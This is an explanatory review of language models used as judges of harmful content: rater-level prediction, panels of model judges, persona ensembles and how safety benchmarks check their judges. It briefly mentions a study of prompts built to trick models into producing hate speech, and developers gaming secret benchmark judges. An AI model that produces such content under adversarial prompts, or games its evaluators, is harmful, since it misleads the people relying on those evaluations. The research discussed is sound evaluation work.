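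Results from Sorensen and colleagues suggest that severity matters more in some datasets than in others. They sorted raters into a few clusters, each with one shared value profile, and checked how well that profile predicted ratings. On the larger DICES dataset, two clusters kept 60% of the usable information. One profile describes a high tolerance for offensive language, and the other a strong reaction to hostility. Most of the usable information in these raters' past ratings therefore seems to have been about their general severity. When four clusters were used, each contained a similar mix of demographic groups.

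On the hate-speech comments, grouping raters into two clusters worked no better than having no information about the rater. Eight clusters kept 46% of the information, and their profiles include more specific reactions, such as tolerance of swearing or discomfort with stereotypes. To predict a person's hate-speech ratings, a judge probably needs more information than how strict that person is.

### Raters with a record and raters without one

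A model trained on individual ratings might also learn how whole groups rate, and use this to predict the ratings of people it has no ratings from. *Beyond Demographics* tests this on five datasets, including DICES-350 and the POPQUORN offensiveness ratings. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, an arbitrary ID number for the rater, or both.

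When the same people appeared in training and testing, demographics improved the predictions on all five tasks. The arbitrary number improved them much more, and adding demographics to it did not substantially improve them further. When the test raters were new, neither made a noticeable difference. The number could not have helped, because new raters' numbers were not in the training data. But demographics should have helped if the model had learned how groups such as older women tend to rate.

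The researchers found the reason by separating raters who shared their exact combination of characteristics with many others from raters whose combination was unique. The gains were largest for the unique raters and inconsistent for the others. In DICES-350, for example, only one rater was a Latino millennial man with a college degree, so the model could use that description to identify him and learn how he rated. A study that has the same raters in training and testing can therefore make demographics look informative when the model has only learned to recognise individuals.

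A judge that relies on past ratings can't predict the ratings of a person who has never rated anything. Like a pollster, a company needs records from a representative panel, not from every member of the public. But the panel will be missing people who refuse to look at harmful content, and demographics can't reliably predict how they would rate it.

Recording a panel's ratings isn't very expensive. Li and colleagues paid $15 an hour, and the median rater took 65 minutes to rate 150 prompts and answer 60 survey questions. This comes to about $16 a person, or 11 cents a rating, before platform fees. At that rate, having 100 people rate 100 prompts each would cost roughly $1,100, and having the same people rate another prompt directly would cost $11. The records are therefore worth buying only if the company wants the panel's views on many more prompts than it has paid people to rate.

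Much shorter records may be enough. On the hate-speech comments, eight past ratings held 87% of the usable information in 32 ratings, and at the same rate of pay they would cost less than a dollar per person. Li and colleagues found that with only 10 or 20 examples, predictions were better if the examples resembled the new prompt, but this advantage disappeared at 50 examples. Choosing similar examples also requires a larger set of ratings to choose from, which reduces the savings.

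The judge also has to make a separate prediction for every member of the panel. Shi and colleagues measured how long this takes on one high-end graphics processor. Qwen3.5-9B needed an average of 131 seconds per prediction when it could write about 4,000 tokens of reasoning. At that speed, predicting 100 people's ratings of one item one after another would take over three and a half hours. SubJudge, a version of the same model they trained to give a personalised score in a single step, would take 50 seconds to make the same 100 predictions. Its error on PluriHarms was 0.166, about the same as Kimi-K3's.

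### Choosing whose votes count

Once a model can predict individual ratings, someone has to decide whose predicted ratings to combine. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Mitchell Gordon and colleagues have the developer make this choice explicitly by specifying the make-up of a jury, for example how many members should be women or over 60. The system picks matching raters from the dataset, predicts how each would rate a new item, and combines these predictions into a verdict.

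Suppose a system could perfectly predict how the ten raters in the opening example would vote on new replies like that one, and that three-quarters of the older raters and none of the younger ones would object. A jury of 12 with the same mix of ages would cast about four votes for "unsafe", so the verdict would be "safe". A jury of nine older and three younger members would cast about seven, so the verdict would be "unsafe". The developer's choice of jury would change the verdict even though the predictions about each person stayed the same.

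*Beyond Demographics* notes that the full jury-learning model, which used each rater's identity, did substantially better than a version that used only demographics. This fits the paper's own results, but it also means a jury depends on the particular people in the dataset. DICES-350 has nine Asian women, so a jury with 12 seats for Asian women would have to count some of them twice.

The same choice comes up when a company uses ratings to train a chatbot. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate a chatbot's replies to prompts about gender. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. The team then trained seven language models on ratings from different groups and had GPT-4o mini score the models' replies for toxicity. Replies from models trained on women's ratings scored about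 3.5 percentage points lower than those from models trained on the same number of men's ratings.

The way the team combined ratings made a bigger difference. Each reply had about three raters, and the team tried five ways of handling their disagreements:

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average for each reply | 0.229 |
| The majority rating | 0.158 |
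| One person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement makes models safer. But averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping every one, even though an average doesn't record who disagreed or how. The results are therefore better evidence for using all the ratings than for keeping different views separate. The poor result from training on unanimous replies may be due to a lack of data, since raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the 1,761 replies, which would leave about 260 for training.

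GPT-4o mini's scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but the scores don't represent the views of the groups whose ratings trained the models. The experiment can't show whether women themselves would find replies from a model trained on women's ratings less toxic.

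## Panels of several model judges

Evaluators who don't trust a single model judge often use several and count the votes. *PersonaHate* (2026), for example, sorted 791,283 texts using six judges, a mix of general language models and dedicated moderation tools. It counted a text as hateful if at least four judges classified it that way, which gave 109,788 hateful texts. It chose that cut-off using posts that people had labelled, but first removed those labelled "offensive", a middle category between hateful and normal. The cut-off therefore wasn't tested on much of the content that people are likely to dispute.

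Supporters of panels hope that different models make different mistakes, which cancel out in a vote. A more ambitious hope is that the models will disagree roughly as a diverse crowd does. Both hopes depend on the models making different errors.

### Effective panel size

Averaging removes only the part of the judges' errors that they don't share, as with human guessers. A formula from survey statistics turns this into an effective panel size, the number of judges with unrelated errors that would be worth as much as the real panel. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r:

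effective size = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

A panel of n judges has an effective size of n independent judges when the correlation r between them is 0, and of one judge when r is 1. As n grows, the effective size approaches 1/r, so a panel with a correlation of 0.5 never exceeds an effective size of two.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their task was language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It has nothing to do with harm, but 100 people had labelled each item, and few harm datasets have that many ratings. A judge was wrong if it disagreed with the majority of those people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391:

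9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 ÷ 4.128 = 2.18

Five of these judges were already worth 1.96 on average, so the other four added little. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates. The best single judge reached 71.8%, and on two similar datasets it beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. (An evaluator needs human labels to find out which judge is best.)

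Choosing models from different developers helped very little. Pairs from the same developer had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The most similar pair, at 0.60, was Claude and Gemini, which come from different developers. Having the judges reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Some of this correlation arises because certain items divide everybody. Kohli also simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels at random from the 100, and these panels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. On the main dataset, the result implies a correlation of about 0.08, so nine such people would count as about 5.5 votes, compared with 2.18 for the nine models. Panels of real people might count as somewhat fewer votes than these random draws, because people who share a view would dissent on the same items.

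A panel equivalent to only two or three independent judges can still be useful when the question has a checkable answer. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) combined seven models with three prompts each to check whether product descriptions supported claims such as "colour: silver". The 21 judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36, which makes them equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, but no single judge beat the majority vote. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. The full panel's accuracy of 95.0% is slightly inflated, because the team accepted most labels without human review when the panel's vote matched the label assigned when the data was generated. An expert who checked 400 of those labels overturned 3%.

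### Whether the votes show the range of opinion

A panel that always matches the majority of people on questions of harm can still miss a group's view, as a single judge can. A panel reflects the range of views only if the share of its judges that rate something "unsafe" matches the share of people who do.

Kohli's panel matched people's answers worst where people disagreed most. To match the human distribution, about 19% of the panel's votes would have had to change on the least divisive third of items, and 35% on the most divisive third. If a population splits 50–35–15, nine randomly chosen people would miss its distribution by about 18% on average, so the panel's small size could explain around half of the mismatch on divisive items. Disagreement within the panel correlated only weakly with disagreement among people (rank correlation 0.30).

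*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) is the closest test on harmful content. It compares 32 models' judgments of whether each of 1,000 online comments was toxic with 176,251 human votes, at least 50 per comment. By the formula above, the 32 judges were worth 1.68 votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.58. The share of judges that labeled a comment toxic estimated the share of people who did about as accurately as the answers of 1.5 randomly chosen people.

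The published figures imply that the panel typically missed the human share by about 34 percentage points, while always answering 50% would have missed by about 27. The constant answer benefits from a sample that deliberately includes as many disputed comments as clear ones. Still, the panel's models evidently tended to vote the same way on comments that divided people.

In the earlier toxicity trial, by contrast, one GPT model's estimate of women's views was about as accurate as the ratings of three to five women. That trial used different comments and models, but it also had the GPT models estimate a percentage instead of giving their own verdicts. An evaluator who wants the crowd's average probably gains more by asking for a percentage than by adding judges.

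Using several judges for the estimating task reduced error only modestly. *From Fallback to Frontline* tested mixtures of similarly sized models from different families. The mixtures consistently had somewhat lower error than the average of their members' individual errors, but many did worse than the best single model. Mixing sizes within a family, or making one model's answers more random, helped even less.

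Averaging the estimates of several models can give a larger error than using the best model alone, if the models' errors are strongly correlated. Suppose two models have mean squared errors of 0.03 and 0.05. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of their estimates has a mean squared error of 0.0297, barely better than the first model alone. If the correlation is 0.7, the average has an error of 0.034, and the evaluator would do better to drop the second model.

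Choosing judges that make different errors may work better than choosing the most accurate ones. On the toxic comments, the five most accurate judges were together worth 1.18 people. Li, Yu and Li replaced up to two of them with less accurate judges that made different errors, which raised this to 1.52, slightly more than all 32 judges together. Agreement with the human majority rose from 68.5% to 68.8%. They chose and tested the panel on the same comments, though, so the gain would probably shrink on new ones.

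### Agreement among models and agreement with people

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether evaluators without human labels can safely trust model judges that agree with each other. Five models and three people per answer rated 1,182 chatbot answers about health, money and everyday life in eight Indian languages. They rated task quality, which has verifiable criteria, as well as whether the language was acceptable and whether the answer contained hallucinations (invented content), both of which the team treats as subjective. They did not rate harm.

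The table gives the average correlation between two raters of each kind:

| Quality rated | Two people | Two models | One model and one person | Model–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Acceptable language | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 66% |

On the two subjective qualities, models agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed much less with people. This can happen if the models share a standard that people don't. For example, if every model rated offensive comments by their swear words while people cared more about whom a comment attacks, the models would agree closely with each other even if they matched people badly. Adding another such model would make the panel look more certain without bringing its ratings closer to people's.

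A rough calculation separates the two sources of agreement. If the models' ratings combine something they share with people, something only models share, and random noise, then the first part accounts for this fraction of the agreement between models:

(model–person correlation)² ÷ (person–person correlation × model–model correlation)

The result is about 70% for task quality, 45% for hallucinations and 34% for acceptable language. So about two-thirds of the models' agreement on acceptable language would come from something that people don't share.

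Mukherjee and colleagues also estimated how much a bigger panel would help. They set one person aside and compared that person's ratings and the models' ratings with the average of the other two people's. On task quality, two models together beat the person. On acceptable language, five models reached a correlation of about 0.38 and an unlimited number would approach 0.40, compared with 0.43 for the person. On hallucinations, the limit was 0.43, compared with 0.44 for the person. On these two measures, even a very large panel of these models would do no better than one more person, but the gap on hallucinations is too small to show that panels are useless for subjective questions.

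Only three people rated each item, so the human figures describe small groups rather than the public. The gap between model–model and model–person agreement ranged from 0.227 in Bengali to 0.005 in Telugu, and only one of the three qualities had verifiable criteria. Still, the study gives a reason to check a panel of models against people before trusting its consensus.

### Why models pick different winners

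*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined why models disagree with each other. In the study, 21 models chose the better of two chatbot replies for 50,013 pairs and also compared each pair on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. When two models picked opposite winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they picked the same winner. In one example, 19 models split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans, although all 19 found the same plan more specific.

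Models seem to differ more in how they weigh a reply's attributes than in how they perceive them. Cao and colleagues estimated the weight each model gave to each attribute. A model's weights hardly changed when estimated from a different half of the data, but the average correlation between two models' weights was only 0.61. Seven people who judged 21 disputed pairs showed a similar pattern, agreeing on 57.6% of the winners and 92.8% of the attributes.

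The 85.9% figure probably overstates how similar the models' perceptions are. It includes only comparisons in which each model gave the same answer whichever reply came first, which removes many uncertain judgements. It also leaves out two models whose answers depended heavily on the order. When two models picked opposite winners, they agreed only 64% to 68% of the time on factual accuracy, correctness of the final answer and quality of strategy, compared with about 50% expected by chance. These were among the attributes that most influenced the models' choices.

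Agreement on which reply was more harmful was 91.5%. This doesn't show that two judges would set the same cut-off, because they can agree that one reply is worse and still disagree about whether to block it.

Different weights make a panel's judgments vary, but not necessarily in the ways people's judgments do. Fitting new weights to the human labels that came with each dataset raised the models' average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0% on new pairs, without retraining any model. An evaluator could in principle use the same method to fit weights to one demographic group's ratings of harm.

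### Panels built from personas

An evaluator can also build a panel from a single model by giving it several personas and combining the answers. This makes the panel's intended make-up explicit, but the personas share all of the model's weaknesses, including its trouble with single demographic profiles. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025), Llama 2 simulated individual raters of hate speech and offensive language. Its personas drifted towards a general view and did not match the people they were supposed to represent, and one persona resembled seven different raters.

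The best results come from *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling*, which tests eight models on eight combinations of race and gender. Each model judged whether social media posts were offensive using four prompts: one with no persona, one naming the persona, one with automatically improved wording, and one describing the values behind the group's past ratings. A small classifier, trained on the group's ratings, then combined the four answers into one prediction.

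The classifier significantly beat the prompt without a persona in 58 of the 64 combinations of model and group, and was never significantly worse. It beat the improved persona prompt in 44 combinations and lost in one. It beat the best simple vote among the four prompts in 29 and lost in two, even though the researchers had used the test data to choose which prompts to include in that vote.

These are good results, but as with single profiles, some of the gain may come from a general correction rather than from each group's perspective. The classifier receives only four yes-or-no answers. If a model calls too few posts offensive, the classifier can learn to label a post offensive when it gets a single "offensive" vote.

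The classifier also needs labelled data from every group. The training set had about 6,400 ratings from White women but only 94 from Native American men. For Hispanic women, who called 65% of the posts offensive, the classifier beat the prompt without a persona on only three of the eight models.

*Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) avoids majority voting. A moderator model applies the platform's policy but consults a second model that represents the community a post targets. The second model gets background material about the community from web searches, which could help it recognise coded language. Other personas can't outvote it, which addresses one common complaint about crowd majorities. But it still has to learn the community's views from text, and only ratings from community members can show whether it has.

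Persona ratings can also supplement human ratings instead of replacing them. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) show how to do this when the available raters differ from the target population. They train a model to predict human ratings from persona ratings, the rater's characteristics and the content, and average its predictions over the target population. They then correct this estimate by adding the average difference between the human ratings they have and the model's predictions, giving more weight to ratings that are under-represented in the sample. If the model predicts that 30% of a population would call a chatbot's replies unsafe, but the weighted human ratings average 8 points above its predictions, the corrected estimate is 38%.

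In partly simulated tests using DICES and another dataset of chatbot ratings, averaging the persona ratings alone gave confidence intervals that often missed the true value. The combined method stayed reliable under more severe sampling bias than competing methods did. In theory, it works if either the predictions or the weights are good enough. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) also combines model and human ratings, and it uses them to estimate each group's average separately.

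The combined method assumes that the recorded characteristics account for any difference between the available raters and the target population. It would fail if people who refuse to rate harmful content judge it differently from volunteers with the same characteristics.

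## How safety evaluations use and check model judges

Researchers and companies publish safety scores for AI systems, and a model judge often decides which replies count as harmful. Several recent evaluations compared the judge only with other models or with a few trained people, and neither comparison can show whether its verdicts reflect a range of views.

### Checks without human ratings

*Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark, Demo-SafetyBench, built from the chatbot prompts in DICES. One model sorted the prompts into 14 topics, such as violence and privacy, and another wrote extra prompts for topics that had few. Three more models then rated how unsafe each prompt was, given an age, gender, race and education level. No people took part in the labelling or the evaluation. GPT-4o had the highest consistency,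 0.87, which the researchers present as evidence of reliable pluralistic evaluation.

They calculated that figure as follows:

consistency = variance between topics ÷ (variance between topics + variance within topics)

The 0.87 doesn't show that GPT-4o's ratings are accurate, or even that it would give the same ratings twice. A judge could score a perfect 1 by giving every violent prompt 0.9 and every privacy prompt 0.3, without distinguishing mild prompts from severe ones, and it would score lower if it did distinguish them within each topic.

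Naseem and colleagues also treat it as a strength that GPT-4o's ratings varied little between demographic profiles. But if groups really disagree about a prompt, a faithful judge's ratings should vary as much as theirs do. The human ratings in DICES would show how much the groups disagree, but the researchers compared the models only with themselves and each other.

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, also relied on model judges alone, but they are more cautious about the results. Eleven models answered 901 socially sensitive prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 then scored each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims, without knowing which model had written it. For judges' scores a, b and c, the combined score is:

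combined score = 0.2 × ln[(e^(a/0.2) + e^(b/0.2) + e^(c/0.2)) ÷ 3]

The combined score always lies between the average and the highest score. If two judges score an answer 0 and the third scores it 0.9, the average is 0.30 but the combined score is 0.68. A single high score therefore counts for much more than it would in a majority vote. But the formula preserves a dissenting model's score, which may not match the view of any group of people.

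To check the judges, the team removed each one in turn and re-ranked the 11 models by their worst 5% of answers. Removing GPT-5.1 left the ranking unchanged, and removing either of the other two judges changed the order of only three of the 55 pairs of models. The judges agreed less about individual answers, so the ranking of models is more dependable than the score of any one answer. Average rank correlations between judges ranged from 0.46 to 0.70, which means that, ignoring ties, two judges put 73% to 85% of pairs of answers in the same order.

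Removing one judge can't reveal a mistake that all three share, because the remaining two would still make it. Abhishek and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on the choice of judges and that they didn't calibrate them against human ratings. Two of the judges were also among the models tested, and one of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked safest by a wide margin. The ranking barely changed when it was removed as a judge, which suggests that its own scores weren't the main reason for its position.

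### Checks against a few trained people

In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) compared their model judges with human experts. They tested 14 models with 43,961 prompts designed to trick them into producing hate speech about 16 minority groups. How often a model resisted could differ by up to 42% depending on which group the prompt attacked. Three other models judged the replies by majority vote. On 2,112 replies labelled by three bilingual experts, the vote matched the human labels 90.5% of the time, with a chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) of 0.77. The best of the three judges, Qwen-3-235B, did equally well alone.

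The researchers asked the experts whether the model had produced the harmful content that the prompt requested. They didn't ask how offensive the replies were, because opinions on that vary with culture and region. This question suited a study of whether the tricks worked, and it probably helped the judges to score well. But a judge can correctly identify that a model has complied with a hateful request even if it would rate the harm of the reply differently from human raters.

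Overall accuracy could also hide differences in judge errors between groups, which matter most to this study. If the judges missed more hateful replies about one group than about another, the tested models would appear to protect the first group better than they do. *Rating the Raters* found that model judges apply different thresholds to different targets. The experts labelled 96 replies per group in each language, so an accuracy of 90% for one group would have a margin of error of about 6 points. Judge errors of around 10% are too small to explain the largest gaps between groups, but they could create or hide small ones.

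*AILuminate* (2025) describes a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, that grades AI systems from Poor to Excellent. Each system answers 12,000 confidential prompts, and several models jointly decide which replies break a written standard. Two companies supplied human labels for training these judges, with three raters per sampled reply and a majority vote. The description of the labeling omits the raters' ages, ethnicities and countries. MLCommons also keeps the judges' identities and voting rule secret so that developers can't use the same judges as a filter and earn a perfect score. This secrecy is justified, but it also prevents outsiders from testing the judges on DICES or DIVE.

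The raters applied a standard rather than giving their own opinions. For replies on medical, legal, financial or electoral matters, for example, they had to consider only whether the reply gave advice and whether it included a disclaimer, not whether it seemed true. The authors acknowledge that the standard follows US cultural norms and that they held no public comment period.

They also say that errors by the judges are the largest source of uncertainty they have observed. They designed the judges to miss as few violations as possible, accepting many false alarms in return. They think this has a limited effect on the grades, because most grades depend on the ratio between a system's violation rate and that of a reference system scored by the same judges. But false alarms push that ratio towards 1. Suppose a system breaks the standard in 1% of its replies and the reference system does so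 in 2%, giving a ratio of 0.5 and a grade of "Very Good". If the judges catch every violation but also flag 3% of the acceptable replies, the measured rates are about 4.0% and 4.9%, so the ratio rises to 0.8 and the grade falls to "Good".

On a results page for French, MLCommons warns of "noise from use of automatic evaluation for subjective criteria". A judge could also consistently apply one group's view of harm, which would be a problem even without noise. In a separate pilot with images and text, none of the automatic judges accurately reproduced the human safety ratings.

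AI companies publish similar figures in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports high rates of harmless replies to harmful requests, and one of the lowest rates of refusing benign requests among recent models. Readers need to know how often the grader makes mistakes, and who provided the labels used to check it, to tell whose idea of "harmless" these rates reflect.

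Three raters couldn't represent a population even if they gave their own opinions. Training them to follow a single standard intentionally removes more of the variation in their judgments. Agreement with such a panel is good evidence that a model judge applies the standard, but the people affected may still reject that standard.

### What trained raters and classifiers missed

DIVE allows a direct comparison with a diverse crowd. Rastogi and colleagues ran two image-safety classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, on its 1,000 prompt-image pairs and took the majority verdict of the policy raters who had seen the same pairs. LlavaGuard called 34% of the pairs unsafe, ShieldGemma 25% and the policy raters 24%. They agreed much more often that a pair was safe than that it was unsafe, especially in the "bias" category:

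| Category | Pairs | All three said safe | All three said unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 450 | 307 (68%) | 16 (4%) |
| Sexually explicit | 300 | 115 (38%) | 51 (17%) |
| Violent | 250 | 87 (35%) | 21 (8%) |

The team then measured how many pairs each classifier or panel had missed among those the crowd found harmful. The policy raters and both classifiers missed many of the bias cases. LlavaGuard and the policy raters missed a smaller share of the explicit and violent cases, while ShieldGemma did better only on the explicit ones.

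Trained people had the same blind spot, so a weakness of machines can't be the only cause. The written policies may also contribute. ShieldGemma scores an image against a list of policies, so a stereotype that breaks none of them will pass. Rastogi and colleagues point out that recognising bias also takes more cultural knowledge. They didn't have the policy raters' demographic details, so they couldn't separate the effect of training from that of background.

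The policy raters' result needs a large correction because the DIVE team favoured pairs on which these raters had disagreed with the submitter or with each other. On 366 of the 1,000 pairs, none of the five policy raters had said "unsafe". A majority of policy raters had called about 53% of the pairs unsafe in the contest that supplied them, compared with 24% of the pairs in DIVE. The dataset therefore overrepresents cases that these raters were likely to have missed. The selection didn't use the classifiers' verdicts, so the classifiers' misses are fairer evidence, although images that divide people are probably harder for classifiers too.

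The comparison also counts only misses, so a classifier that called everything unsafe would appear to make no errors. For each crowd rater, the team used the higher of two scores, harm to self and harm to others, which makes the crowd look stricter. But these choices affect all three categories, so they don't readily explain why bias stands out.

Evaluators who validate a judge only against policy raters cannot detect errors that the judge and those raters share. On the 307 bias pairs that both classifiers and the policy raters passed, they would have counted every verdict as correct, including any that the crowd considered wrong.

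### Settling what "harmful" means

Even a model judge that predicted every group's ratings perfectly would face objections unrelated to accuracy. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) starts from the fact that "harmful" has several legitimate meanings, including physical, emotional and reputational harm. If a chatbot reveals an embarrassing truth about a private person, a judge that checks for physical harm will rate the reply safe, while one that checks for reputational harm will rate it unsafe. Choosing one meaning still leaves borderline cases, because no clear line separates an upsetting remark from an emotionally harmful one.

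Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for when a model picks one meaning of a word that is open to interpretation, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally settle it. The user receives a label that looks like a fact and may never learn that the word was ambiguous or the case borderline. A detailed rubric can specify which kind of harm to look for, but the model still has to decide how much of it is too much.

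This argument also gives a reason to be wary of agreement among judges. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which models applying a rule about humanity's benefit disagreed in 85% of the scenarios. The experimenters treated this as inconsistency to fix, for example by tightening the rule. Gur-Arieh and colleagues see it as a sign that the rule leaves a moral choice open. If all the models had agreed, that choice would still have existed but been harder to notice.

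One objection is that people also decide what contested words mean. A written policy defines harm for everyone it covers, and policy raters have to put borderline cases in one category or the other. Gur-Arieh and colleagues answer that institutions usually have identifiable authors, stated reasons and ways to appeal. A model, by contrast, applies its reading to huge numbers of cases, and people tend to treat its answer as final. A model differs less from a labelling team than from a court in these respects, since nobody can appeal against the majority vote of three contracted raters.

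The objection is therefore strongest when an evaluator asks a model whether something is "harmful" without defining the word, and weaker when the judge applies a public standard that outsiders can dispute. An evaluator can also make the choice of definition visible by asking about physical, emotional and reputational harm separately, or by asking for a verdict under each of several definitions. At the price Hakimi and colleagues paid, ten such labels would cost about a cent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues similarly recommend presenting several interpretations side by side, with a short reason for each. Their paper is conceptual, so it doesn't measure how often an unstated choice of definition changes a verdict.

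### A say or a prediction

The other objection is that the people affected may be owed a say in what counts as harm, not just an accurate prediction of what they would say. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that excluding people from decisions about what contested words mean can be an injustice in itself. They add that people who expect others to dismiss their views may stop sharing them.

Elections show why accuracy isn't enough to settle this question. Even if a pollster could predict every vote, few people would agree to cancel the election. Voting gives the winner authority, and a campaign lets people change each other's minds and argue about what the election should be about. Similarly, a model might correctly predict that most Black raters would object to the chatbot's reply about the lynching tree, but the prediction wouldn't give them a chance to explain the objection, persuade other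 raters or challenge the question.

But ordinary crowd rating gives very few people a say, and only a limited one. Nobody chose the 104 raters in DICES-350 to speak for anyone else. They picked from fixed answers to the researchers' questions and had no control over how anyone used the results. That is closer to a poll than to an election, so replacing the raters with a model takes away less than the objection suggests. DIVE's raters could also explain their answers, and they left 5,372 comments. Researchers can learn from these why people objected, but they don't have to act on them.

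If affected people are owed a say, they need to be involved earlier, when someone decides what to test and what counts as a violation. In an exploratory study for *AILuminate*, the Indian organisation Tattle Civic Tech worked with social workers, psychologists, journalists and researchers to write 1,000 Hindi prompts about hate and 1,000 about sex-related crimes. These experts helped to decide what a future benchmark might test, but not what it would count as a violation. They also weren't necessarily the people whom such content targets.

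One compromise is to let a model judge clear cases and leave contested ones to people. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a moderation system in which a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. When its verdicts conflict, the case goes to the people who write the policy, who can clarify or revise it. People then decide some of the hardest cases with modest effort, but the system finds cases where the policy's wording changes the model's verdict, which may not be the cases that divide the public. A model that is confidently wrong about a group's view will give the same verdict under every paraphrase. Similarly, checking for disagreement between LlavaGuard, ShieldGemma and the policy raters would have flagged none of the 307 bias pairs that all of them passed.

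Evaluators can partly close this gap by also sending people a random sample of the model's confident verdicts. If members of a group would object to 5% of the content that the model passes, a random sample of 100 passed items will include at least one they object to more than 99% of the time. Members of that group would have to review the sample, because policy raters might pass the same items as the model.
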